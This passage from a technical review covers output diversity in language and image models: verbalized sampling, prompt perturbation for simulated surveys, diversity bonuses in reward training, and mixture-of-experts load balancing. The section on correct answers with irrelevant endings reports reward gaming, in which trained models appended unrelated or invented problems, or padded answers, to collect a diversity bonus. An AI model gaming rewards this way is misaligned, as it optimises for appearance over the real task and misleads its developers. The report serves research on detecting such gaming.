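Zhang and colleagues also used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers to each. Direct prompting produced 10% of the valid answers, a plain list 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. With either kind of list, 96% of the answers were correct, down from almost 100% with direct prompting.

Which list is better depends on the target distribution. When models wrote probabilities for all the states, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The divergence was 0.13 nats for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list. For a geography quiz, where each state should be equally likely, the plain list is better, because naming every state once matches an even distribution exactly, while GPT-4.1's stated probabilities diverged from it by 0.35 nats.

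On 300 factual questions with one right answer, accuracy was 31.0% for direct prompting and 32.9% for verbalized sampling. The test scored the answer with the highest stated probability, or the first on the list, rather than one drawn at random. The result therefore supports verbalized sampling only when the program or the user takes the top answer. A random draw could pick a less likely and wrong answer, and there is no reason to use one for such questions.

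In the safety test, which gave six models 353 harmful requests, the refusal rate was 98.2% with direct prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling, a difference within the reported spread between models. The refusals varied in wording, which is the right kind of variety when a model has to follow a firm rule.

### Changing the prompt for each call

Some uses need a separate answer from each call. In simulated surveys, researchers describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and pool the answers from many such personas. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. When they repeated some of the calls 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of persona and question.

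The pooled answers missed the real results by an average of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking once for the whole population's distribution cut the error to 0.22, and verbalized sampling did about equally well. But a distribution can't be used to simulate a conversation, so for cases where each persona must answer, the researchers propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, a modification of Lisa Argyle's survey method.

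For each call, a program randomly picks one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona. This gives 36 versions of the prompt without extra calls. The error fell to 0.36. In a smaller test on 20 of the questions, changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had no effect, and a temperature of 1.5 gave about an eighth of the improvement.

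Almost any added variation would bring a collapsed model closer to a spread-out target, so the researchers checked whether the new answers had the right pattern. The correlation between the gaps separating Democratic and Republican personas and the real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68. There is still no explanation for why the order of the options changes the answer of an otherwise fixed persona.

Other methods also bring in variation from outside. String Seed of Thought, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists among the prompting methods, uses random strings. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had the model think in different languages and pooled the results, which broadened its coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

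### Whether the loss is in the weights

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues, who tested something different, conclude that prompting can reduce the loss.

In their Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues tested one change at inference time, switching off written reasoning. This did not restore diversity on most tasks, but the result does not show whether asking the model for a list would have worked.

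Jang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the cause is in the weights, at least for small categorical targets. In the OLMo 2 family, the average error in sampling from a stated distribution rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. They also took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, and added it to the base model in steps without changing the prompt. For a Qwen model, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it.

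Tuned models can still describe distributions they fail to sample from. The most likely explanation is that training changed how the model responds to a request for one answer, without erasing the alternatives. When asked for a list, the same model samples from a different, more varied distribution.

Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on poems gives an estimate of how much diversity survives post-training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), while verbalized sampling kept it at about 30% throughout. Prompting recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, as measured by embeddings on this one task. The lost diversity may include bad poems as well as good ones.

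*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites further evidence that sameness comes from the weights. Liu found that after preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the sampled answers to the same question had the same meaning. But many of those questions have one right answer, so some of this sameness is an intended result of the training.

### When a prompt is enough

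A prompt is enough when the model includes the good alternatives in a list and someone can use them in that form. For example, a writer can ask for ten titles. To simulate a die, the model can state the probability of each face and a program can use those probabilities to roll. A developer should try a plain list first, and ask for probabilities as well if the proportions matter or the items in the list are too similar.

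Asking for a list is expensive when the outputs are long, because a user who wants one story has to pay for five. It also works less well with weaker models. The larger models that Zhang and colleagues compared gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones, and usually lost less quality. For ordinary requests for one answer to give varied results at normal cost, the developer needs to change the training.

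Training is also necessary when the model lacks the alternatives. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can only shift probability among answers the model could already produce. If a view or method never appears in long lists generated with several differently worded prompts, the developer probably has to add examples of it to the training data.

Reinforcement learning also needs varied answers, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on controllable sampling, describes how improvement stalls once the samples are all variants of one solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest using verbalized sampling to get more varied answers during this training, but they did not test it. Jang and colleagues think a lasting fix should come from changing the training objective, and one of their proposals is to reward groups of samples instead of single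 answers.

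## Rewarding diversity during training, and how the reward is gamed

MARA and related methods use the formula for the optimum to calculate how much to raise the reward of each rare answer. An older, simpler approach adds a measure of diversity to the reward. The model then learns to do whatever raises that measure, which may not be what the developer intended.

### Why reward training needs exploration

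GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group with the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer is wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, call such stretches of training "reward deserts".

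The remedy is exploration, which means trying answers other than the ones the model currently favours. To test whether it helps, Hu and colleagues sorted the answers sampled during GRPO training into a more varied and a less varied set, and trained a model on each. Compared with the model trained on the less varied set, the one trained on the more varied set had a lower share of questions on which every sampled answer was wrong (by 3.1 points) and on which every answer was right (by 1.1 points). It also scored 1.8 points higher on test questions in maths and 2.6 points higher in other subjects.

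Ordinary reward training also reduces exploration within an answer. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3 on logic puzzles and tested it on hard competition maths. They used a classifier to label each passage of the model's written reasoning by function. After reward training, passages that proposed a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per attempt, and passages that abandoned an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The researchers attribute these drops to the training puzzles, where the model's first approach was usually right by then and detours seldom changed the result. The first approach is often wrong on hard maths problems like those in the test.

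### The entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, training maximises

average reward + α H

where H is the entropy of the model's output distribution in natural logarithms and α is the weight of the bonus. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely, so the bonus works like a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability. The optimum is therefore

p\*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

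Suppose a question has five possible answers, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and α is 0.5. Each correct answer is then exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as each wrong one.

| Correct options out of five | Probability of each correct option | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 42% | 17% |
| 3 | 31% | 8% |
| 4 | 24% | 3% |

The 35% error rate results from optimising the objective. A model that always gives the one correct answer scores 1, while the optimal model scores 1.22, with 0.65 from the reward and 0.57 from the bonus.

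Lowering α to 0.1 cuts the error rate with one correct option to about 0.02%. But that figure depends on having only four wrong answers, and a question answered in text has vastly more. With a million wrong answers and one correct one, the same α would give an error rate of 98%. Real training does less damage because it starts from a model that already avoids most nonsense and stops long before the optimum.

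### Tasks with few solutions and tasks with many

Some researchers report that raising entropy improves reasoning, while others report that lowering it does. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported both effects in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. On Countdown, an entropy bonus beat plain GRPO and an entropy penalty did worse. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the penalty beat plain GRPO and the bonus did worse.

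Countdown gives the model three or four numbers and asks for an equation that uses each of them once to reach a target. For example, 25 + 5 × 3 reaches 40. Such puzzles often have many solutions, and Gai and colleagues suspected that this explained the effect of an entropy bonus on pass@8. They defined a task's solution multiplicity as the average number of different correct solutions per problem. They estimated it on 200 problems from each of four tasks and compared it with the bonus's effect.

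| Task | Solution multiplicity | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about liars) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Maths | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 (a variant of Countdown) | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern matches the five-option example. The evidence comes from only four tasks, which differ in more than the number of solutions. But pass@8 is a lenient test for a diversity bonus, since only one of eight answers has to be right, and the bonus still failed it on the two tasks with the fewest solutions. A developer can count solutions the same way on a few hundred problems before deciding whether to add a bonus.

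Gai and colleagues' own method, differential smoothing, subtracts a small multiple of log p(y) from the advantage of each correct answer. Log p(y) is more negative for rarer answers, so a rare correct answer gains more than a common one. For wrong answers, the method adds a multiple of log p(y) instead, so rare mistakes lose more than common ones.

On maths, this method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. In a test with 8,192 attempts per problem, the GRPO model scored 3.8 points below the base model, while the model trained with the new method scored 1.6 points above it. One weakness of the formula is that a correct answer can earn a larger bonus just by being longer, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

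Gai and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that, for any entropy bonus, some setting of a bonus applied only to correct answers is at least as accurate and at least as diverse, without moving further from the reference model. Their diversity measure equals the collision probability among correct answers minus 1, so a lower value means more diversity. The printed theorem gives their method the higher value, so the inequality is probably reversed. The underlying idea is sound, because both bonuses can spread probability among correct answers in the same way, but only the entropy bonus also spreads it among wrong answers.

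### Bonuses for distance and novelty

An entropy bonus uses only the model's probabilities, so it rewards ten wordings of one solution as readily as ten solutions. A distance bonus looks at the answers themselves. In DIVER, Hu and colleagues' method, the reward becomes

r′ = r + λ d

where d is the answer's average distance from the other answers in its group and λ is the weight. They tried two distances. One is 1 minus BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. The other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group, so an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

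A known flaw of rewarding the average distance between answers is that a model can earn a high bonus with just two kinds of answer. By cosine distance, four answers split evenly between two opposite directions average 1.33, while four unrelated answers average only 1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled it 100 times.

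| Training | Different cities | Most frequent | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | 2 | Tokyo, 97 | 1.1 |
| Bonus for average distance | 4 | New Orleans, 48, and Asheville, 37 | 2.6 |
| Bonus for the determinant | 11 | Budapest, 45 | 3.4 |

The last row is their own method, DQO, which computes the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the answers. The determinant measures the volume that the answers' embeddings span. Near-copies add almost no volume, so two tight groups of answers score low however far apart they are. The final column, one divided by the collision probability, improves less than the count of cities because seven of the eleven cities came up only once.

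A novelty bonus compares each answer with what a fixed reference model would have written. Maniparambil and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. For each correct answer, the reference model gives the negative log-probability of every token, which is high when the token is surprising.
2. The novelty score is the average over the 100 most surprising tokens.
3. The score is rescaled to show how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for correct answers to the same question, with a limit of two either way.
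4. The reward changes by 0.1 for each standard deviation.

They leave out the other tokens because the solutions run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. The scores of different solutions to one question hardly differ when averaged over all the tokens. Using only the most surprising tokens makes the differences more than ten times as large.

A set of answers can score high on novelty and low on distance, or the reverse. Eight answers that all use the same unusual method are novel but close together, while eight ordinary answers can be far apart.

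### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

Chen and colleagues first trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. When asked how many coins Gretchen has if she has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones, it correctly answered 110, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The solution earned the reward for correctness, and the unrelated text made the response different from the others in its group.

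The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the answer and the question, but the model still gamed the reward. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it added an invented problem about walking Bobby's dog. This problem shared a name and a style with the question, which was enough for it to count as relevant.

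Replacing the answer checker with a reward model that scored the whole response stopped the gaming. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on the final answer is inherently open to this kind of gaming when combined with a diversity objective. A reward model has its own weaknesses, but it can at least give a lower score to a response that includes irrelevant text, such as a paragraph about a dog.

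Even with a reward model, too much weight on diversity ruins the answers. DQO adds a constant to the diagonal of its similarity table, which keeps the diversity score from falling without limit when two answers are nearly identical. A smaller constant puts more pressure on the model to vary its answers. The results below are for Dolly, a set of general instructions.

| Constant | Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | Average reward, one answer | Average reward, best of ten |
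|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

The first reduction increased variety and slightly improved quality. The second increased variety further but almost halved the reward for a single answer. The best of ten answers was now worse than a typical single answer had been before, so the extra variety didn't help even someone willing to choose among drafts. A developer who tried only the first two settings could easily have concluded that more diversity is always better.

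### Quality gates

In DIVER, the quality gate is correctness. Hu and colleagues compared four versions of their distance bonus, with and without it:

- With the bonus for correct answers only, the model performed best on the tests.
- With the bonus for all answers, test scores fell severely and answers became extremely long.
- With the bonus for wrong answers only, the same two things happened.
- With the bonus for all answers and a penalty on length, the answers stayed shorter but accuracy was still poor.

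Long, rambling answers differ from one another more than short ones do, so a model could easily earn the diversity bonus by writing longer answers. The length penalty stopped this, but the incentive to game the bonus remained, because on a hard problem it is much easier to give a different answer than a correct one.

GRPO's formula makes this worse. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the bonus, λd. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, so even a tiny bonus trains the model to vary its mistakes as strongly as a large one would. A gate prevents this, but the same cancellation still happens when all eight answers are correct, so on easy questions training rewards only diversity.

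Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and gradually reduce λ, so that the model explores early and concentrates on accuracy later. They offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the practical safeguards matter more. For a finished answer, the bonus amounts to the diversity score, so two correct answers no longer earn the same reward, and the result with no gate shows how far a model can be drawn away from the intended behaviour.

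With them in place, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1% on six maths tests, compared with 40.7% for a variant of GRPO and 41.8% for a method that controls entropy. On the 2025 AIME exam, its pass@32 was 6.7 points higher than the entropy method's, a difference of two problems out of 30.

Even so, a gate that checks only correctness would have accepted Gretchen's 110 coins, irrelevant ending included.

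### Multiplying the reward instead of adding to it

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a different kind of bonus for image generators. For each picture, they measure the distance d to the most similar other picture in the group. They then multiply the picture's advantage by d, but only if the advantage is positive.

Suppose a poor picture has an advantage of −0.2 and a d of 0.5. An additive bonus with a weight of 1 would raise its advantage to 0.3, so training would make a poor picture more likely because it is unusual. Under GARDO's rule the advantage stays at −0.2. If two good pictures both have an advantage of 1, but one has a d of 0.5 and the other a d of 0.05, the rule reduces their advantages to 0.5 and 0.05. Training then reinforces the more distinctive picture ten times as strongly, and it doesn't reinforce an exact copy at all.

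He and colleagues prefer to multiply reward by diversity because this needs no weight to balance them, and neither can dominate the other. They also stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation, because when the pictures are similar, this division magnifies small and often meaningless differences in reward.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which tests whether a picture shows the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Adding the diversity rule to the rest of their method raised the average distance between pictures from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original model's 21.8. The GenEval score stayed at 0.95, and a separate model that predicts human preferences rated the pictures higher than before. This comparison supports the rule as a whole but doesn't separate the effect of multiplying from that of rewarding diversity only in above-average pictures.

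### Entropy and novelty compared

Maniparambil and colleagues compared an entropy bonus with their novelty bonus in a small pilot, using two kinds of puzzle and shorter answers. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult maths problems, both peaked at a pass@32 of 28.0%. The entropy run reached its peak after five training steps and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. Two other entropy-based variants fell to 17.0% and 14.0%.

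The difference is probably because the entropy bonus spreads probability more evenly across all answers, including wrong ones, whereas the novelty bonus rewards only correct answers. So the test compared a bonus that was not restricted to correct answers with one that was, as much as it compared entropy with novelty. The researchers treat the test as a way to choose which method to scale up, and did not run the entropy bonus at full size.

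At full size, pass@32 was 36.0% with the novelty bonus and 29.0% without it. The two models solved 20 problems in common, the novelty model alone solved 16, and the other model alone solved 9. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the gain may be partly luck. But the reasoning did change as intended, with tentative ideas back up to 1.2 per attempt and abandoned approaches back up to 0.41.

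The bonus also reduced accuracy on two kinds of puzzle used for training, though it raised accuracy on two others. On Bridges, in which the player connects islands, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 79.5% to 46.0%. For a developer whose users want Bridges puzzles solved, that loss would outweigh any gain on competition maths.

### When the entropy holds and the variety disappears

Entropy, distance and novelty are measurable surrogates that training optimises in place of the variety people want. A model can keep a surrogate high without deliberately gaming it, and image generators are a clear example.

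Many of them turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. During reward training, each step moves the picture in a direction the model chooses and adds some fresh noise. The entropy of a step is

H = (D/2) log(2πe v)

where D is the number of values that describe the picture and v is the variance of the added noise. A fixed schedule sets v, so nothing the model learns can change H. Training can steer every picture towards the same face in the same pose, and the entropy will stay exactly where it was.

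In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on FLUX, an open-weight image generator. They proposed perceptual entropy, which measures how spread out the samples are after a vision network has converted them into features such as content and style. The table compares several ways of training FLUX, based on 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. The effective number of pictures is the Vendi score, and the preference score comes from a model that was not used as the reward.

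| | Average distance between pictures | Effective number of pictures, out of 100 | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.312 |
| Reward training | 0.54 | 2.8 | 0.337 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.61 | 3.6 | 0.323 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.53 | 2.7 | 0.332 |
| With a perceptual entropy bonus | 0.69 | 4.5 | 0.332 |

The perceptual bonus restored nearly all of the lost variety, while the ordinary bonus restored none, at the same preference score. The test was fair because the bonus used features from one network and the diversity scores in the table came from another. When perceptual entropy was built into the reward with a higher weight, the average distance rose to 0.78, above the original model's, so this bonus too can overshoot if the goal is to match the original model's diversity.

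Entropy can also mislead in language models, even though they don't have a fixed noise schedule. An example is the model that ended every story with a wedding party. Similarly, a network can satisfy the penalties meant to balance its experts without achieving what the penalties are for.

### Signs to watch during training

A developer who adds a diversity bonus should track the length of correct and wrong answers separately. If answers grow longer while accuracy stays flat or falls, the model is probably getting the bonus by writing longer answers. Capping length may hide this symptom, as it did in the DIVER comparison, so it is better to check which answers receive the bonus.

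Relevance is harder to measure automatically, as the problem about Bobby's dog shows. Reading a few dozen of the answers with the largest bonuses takes little time, and the text after the final answer deserves particular attention. If that text is unrelated to the question, the reward needs to cover the whole response.

Developers should track accuracy per sample on the training tasks as well as on the tests, because pass@k can rise while single answers get worse. If they save regular checkpoints, they can go back to an earlier one when a run peaks early, as the entropy run did at step five.

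The remaining sign is diversity among correct outputs, measured with a metric the bonus does not use. If the bonus rewards distance between embeddings, the developer could count the different solution methods in a sample of correct answers. When total diversity rises but this count does not, the developer should lower the bonus's weight or tighten the gate.

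## Balancing the use of experts inside a model

Some diversity constraints apply inside the network, such as the rule that spreads tokens evenly over a model's experts. These are easier to study than constraints on outputs because a developer can count exactly how often the model uses each part.

### Experts, routers and routing collapse

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take the place of the feed-forward network, a block of calculations in each layer that every token passes through in an ordinary language model. Each such layer processes a token in three steps:

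1. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network.
2. The layer selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

As long as K stays small, the developer can add experts, and with them parameters, without adding much computation per token.

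The router and the experts learn at the same time, which makes the routing unstable. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training learns faster, so its outputs become more useful and the router sends it even more tokens. Researchers call the resulting imbalance routing collapse. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained a model with 64 experts per layer and no balancing, first on books and then on code. By the end of training, the busiest expert in a layer processed about seven times an equal share of the tokens, while 45% of the experts received less than a quarter of an equal share and 16% received almost nothing.

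Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give two reasons to prevent uneven use of experts. An expert that rarely receives tokens hardly learns, so its parameters take up memory for little benefit. Developers also usually spread the experts of a large model over many chips, so the other chips have to wait for one that holds a popular expert.

The two reasons require different kinds of balance. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) note in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that every expert can get enough tokens over the whole of training even if individual small batches of text use the experts unevenly. But the hardware runs fastest when the load is even at every step.

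### The load-balancing loss

The usual remedy is an extra term in the training objective, the load-balancing loss:

L = N Σ f P

where the sum runs over the N experts in a layer, f is the share of selections that went to an expert, and P is the average probability that the router gave it. (The router's scores for each token, once rescaled, add up to 1 across the experts.) Developers multiply L by a coefficient and add it to the language-modelling loss, the next-token loss from pretraining.

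If four experts are used equally, each f and each P is 0.25, and L is 1. If one expert gets 70% of the selections and the others get 10% each, and the average probabilities match these shares, L rises to 2.08.

The formula needs both f and P because an expert is either selected or not. A tiny change in a score usually changes no selections, so training can't improve f directly by small steps. Instead, it treats f as fixed and changes P. In the example, moving a small amount of probability from the busy expert to one of the others lowers L by 2.4 times that amount. Training therefore lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones, and developers rely on the selections changing as a result.

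### Balance within a small batch or across a large one

A training step for a large model uses hundreds of sequences of text, which developers split into small batches so that many chips can work at once. Common training software calculates the load-balancing loss for each small batch and averages the results. A small batch may contain only a few sequences, often from a single domain such as code. The loss then pushes the router to spread the tokens of one program over all the experts, which makes it hard for any of them to specialise in code.

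Qiu and colleagues had the chips share their counts, so that f covered the whole batch. A few experts can then process most of the code, as long as other experts process most of the other text. The table shows the effect on perplexity and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

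| Model size | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63% |
| 3.4 billion parameters | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48% |
| 15 billion parameters | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99% |
| 15 billion parameters | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78% |
| 43 billion parameters | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98% |
| 43 billion parameters | 128, plus a running count | 5.779 | 57.30% |

A larger batch contains more varied text, but its extra tokens also make f less noisy. To find out which mattered, the researchers ran a shuffled control on the smallest model, calculating f from only as many tokens as a small batch contains, picked at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041 and MMLU was 43.37%, almost as good as with all 512 sequences, so the improvement came from the mix of text.

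Weakening the loss computed on small batches helped much less than computing it across the whole batch. Halving the coefficient lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, about a tenth of the improvement from whole-batch balancing. Cutting the coefficient to an eighth gave 8.159.

Experts also specialised more with whole-batch balancing. Many had a selection frequency above 0.2 on maths, and several types of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts. With small-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or maths.

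A developer should decide before training starts whether to balance expert use over small batches or the whole batch, because the router's choices settle early. In a longer run of the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with small-batch balancing throughout and 7.199 with whole-batch balancing. Switching from small-batch to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, which closed just over half of the gap.

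The wider scope slows training somewhat, because individual chips can still be overloaded. For the largest model, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding a small-batch loss with 1% of the main loss's weight reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. This combination uses a strong constraint across the whole batch for learning and a very weak one within small batches for the hardware.

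### Router directions that become more alike

Even with a sensible scope, the loss has a side effect on the router. The router stores a direction for each expert, and a token scores higher for an expert the more closely its hidden state points in that expert's direction. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that language-modelling training changes both the selected expert's router direction and its input weights along the line of the token's hidden state, and leaves the directions of unselected experts unchanged. Over time, each direction becomes a kind of summary of the tokens its expert has processed.

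The load-balancing loss includes every expert's probability through P, so each token now moves every router direction, including those of experts that don't process it. Hidden states tend to share a component because their average isn't zero, and all the router directions can absorb it.

To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each from the same starting weights, one with the load-balancing loss and the other with a method that adds no balancing gradient to the router. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the router directions in three layers.

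| Layer | With the loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

So a constraint meant to keep many different experts in use made the router worse at telling them apart. The load-balancing loss may not be the only cause, because the model trained with it also had a penalty on the size of the router's scores. The practical damage was small at this scale. Perplexity on the training data was 15.09 with the load-balancing loss and 15.01 without it.

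The researchers also replaced the trained router with a running average of the hidden states that each expert had processed, and sent each token to the experts with the most similar averages. This router had the most even load of the four they compared, and its perplexity was only 2.6% higher than that of the best trained router. Much of what a router learns therefore seems to be a summary of each expert's past tokens, and the load-balancing loss blurs this information.

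### Balancing with a bias

The method without a balancing gradient comes from researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a bias, a number that affects only whether the layer selects it:

1. Every bias starts at zero.
2. For each token, the layer selects the K experts with the highest sums of score and bias. It still weights their outputs by the scores alone.
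3. After each batch, a program counts the tokens that each expert received. It lowers the bias of every expert above the average by 0.001 and raises the bias of every expert below it by 0.001.

For example, a busy expert with a score of 0.50 and a bias of −0.03 has an adjusted score of 0.47, so the token goes instead to an expert with a score of 0.48 and no bias. Wang and colleagues measured overload as how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an equal share, divided by that share. An overload of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 means the busiest expert has twice an equal share.

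| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Load-balancing loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion parameters | Load-balancing loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The improvement in balance is large, but part of the improvement in perplexity may be due to the number of sequences each method balances over. Wang and colleagues define their load-balancing loss over a single sequence, whereas the bias responds to counts from a whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods over equal numbers of sequences, the loss did slightly better with 512 sequences, at a perplexity of 8.038 against 8.080 for the bias. With four sequences, the bias did much worse, at 8.521 against 8.167 for the loss.

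In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) also found the bias method weaker. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, their model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 0.663 with the load-balancing loss and 0.643 with the bias. A smaller model averaged 0.540 with the loss and 0.508 with the bias. They suggest that small batches may have caused the smaller model's poor result, but the larger model, which they had tuned separately with a larger batch, also scored lower with the bias. The bias method is clearly better at evening out the load, but its effect on model quality varies between studies.

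A stricter rule could guarantee perfect balance, but it can also ruin the training it is meant to support. In Expert Choice routing, each expert picks the same number of tokens from a batch. Whether an expert picks a particular token then depends on later tokens in the same text, so the routing can reveal the next token during training. This hint isn't available when the model writes new text. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with nine Expert Choice layers, 16 experts per layer and two experts per token could leak about 50 bits per token, while 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

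### Controllers that respond to the size of the error

The bias method corrects an imbalance by the same small step, whether the imbalance is slight or severe. This becomes a problem when a model has many experts and uses few of them per token, because loads can then change quickly. Two papers from 2026 treat balancing as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots.

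*ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes each expert's bias in proportion to how far its load is from an equal share, and adds a further correction when the imbalance is growing. The researchers tested the method on a model with 18.9 billion parameters that uses 3 of 768 experts for each token, so an equal share is 0.4% of the tokens. They compared it with the load-balancing loss, the fixed-step bias and Quantile Balancing, the method used in the Kimi K3 model. Quantile Balancing sets each bias to the level that would have given the expert about an equal share of the latest batch. The table shows the worst overload at any step in any of the main layers, and what it means for the busiest expert.

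| Method | Worst overload | Tokens through the busiest expert at that moment | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | 70.76 | 28% | 1.7527 |
| Fixed-step bias | 211.19 | 83% | 1.7426 |
| Quantile Balancing | 31.11 | 13% | 1.7432 |
| ID Balancing | 15.33 | 6% | 1.7426 |

The fixed-step bias let one expert process most of the tokens for a time early in training. It recovered later, and its average overload over the last 1,000 steps was 0.73, close to ID Balancing's 0.70. Both methods reached the same final language-modelling loss, even though the fixed-step bias had a worst overload 14 times as large. Better load control helps the hardware, but here it didn't visibly improve the model's text prediction.

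Hou and Yurtsever's controller also makes larger corrections for larger errors, but leaves out the extra correction for growing imbalance. In their experiment with books and code, the average overload at the end was 1.27 with the load-balancing loss, 0.80 with the fixed-step bias and 0.40 with their method. Perplexity was between 3.29 and 3.31 for all three and 3.30 for the unbalanced model, so even routing collapse had no measurable effect on learning in this experiment.

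In another experiment, tighter balance had a drawback. Hou and Yurtsever further trained OLMoE, a finished model from the Allen Institute, on code and then measured how much it had forgotten.

| | Overload | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 55% |
| No balancing | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Load-balancing loss | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
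| Fixed-step bias | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Hou and Yurtsever's controller | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

All four versions learned code equally well, but the two with the most even load forgot more. Hou and Yurtsever argue that balancing forced code tokens onto experts that held other knowledge, which training then overwrote. They did not test this directly, but it fits the results. Some of the imbalance was useful here because it kept code training from changing unrelated experts.

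Very small corrections may be a compromise for this stage. When Jin and colleagues continued training one of their models with corrections a thousand times weaker than usual, overload fell from about 6 to 1.4, and the language-modelling loss in the second half of training stayed within 0.001 of that of a run with fixed biases. They compared only loss and load, not how much the model forgot.

### A lower loss with a less even load

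All these methods can fail to balance the load, and the load-balancing loss can also fall when the balance gets worse. Tao and colleagues show this in an example with two experts and six tokens, where each token goes to the expert with the higher probability.

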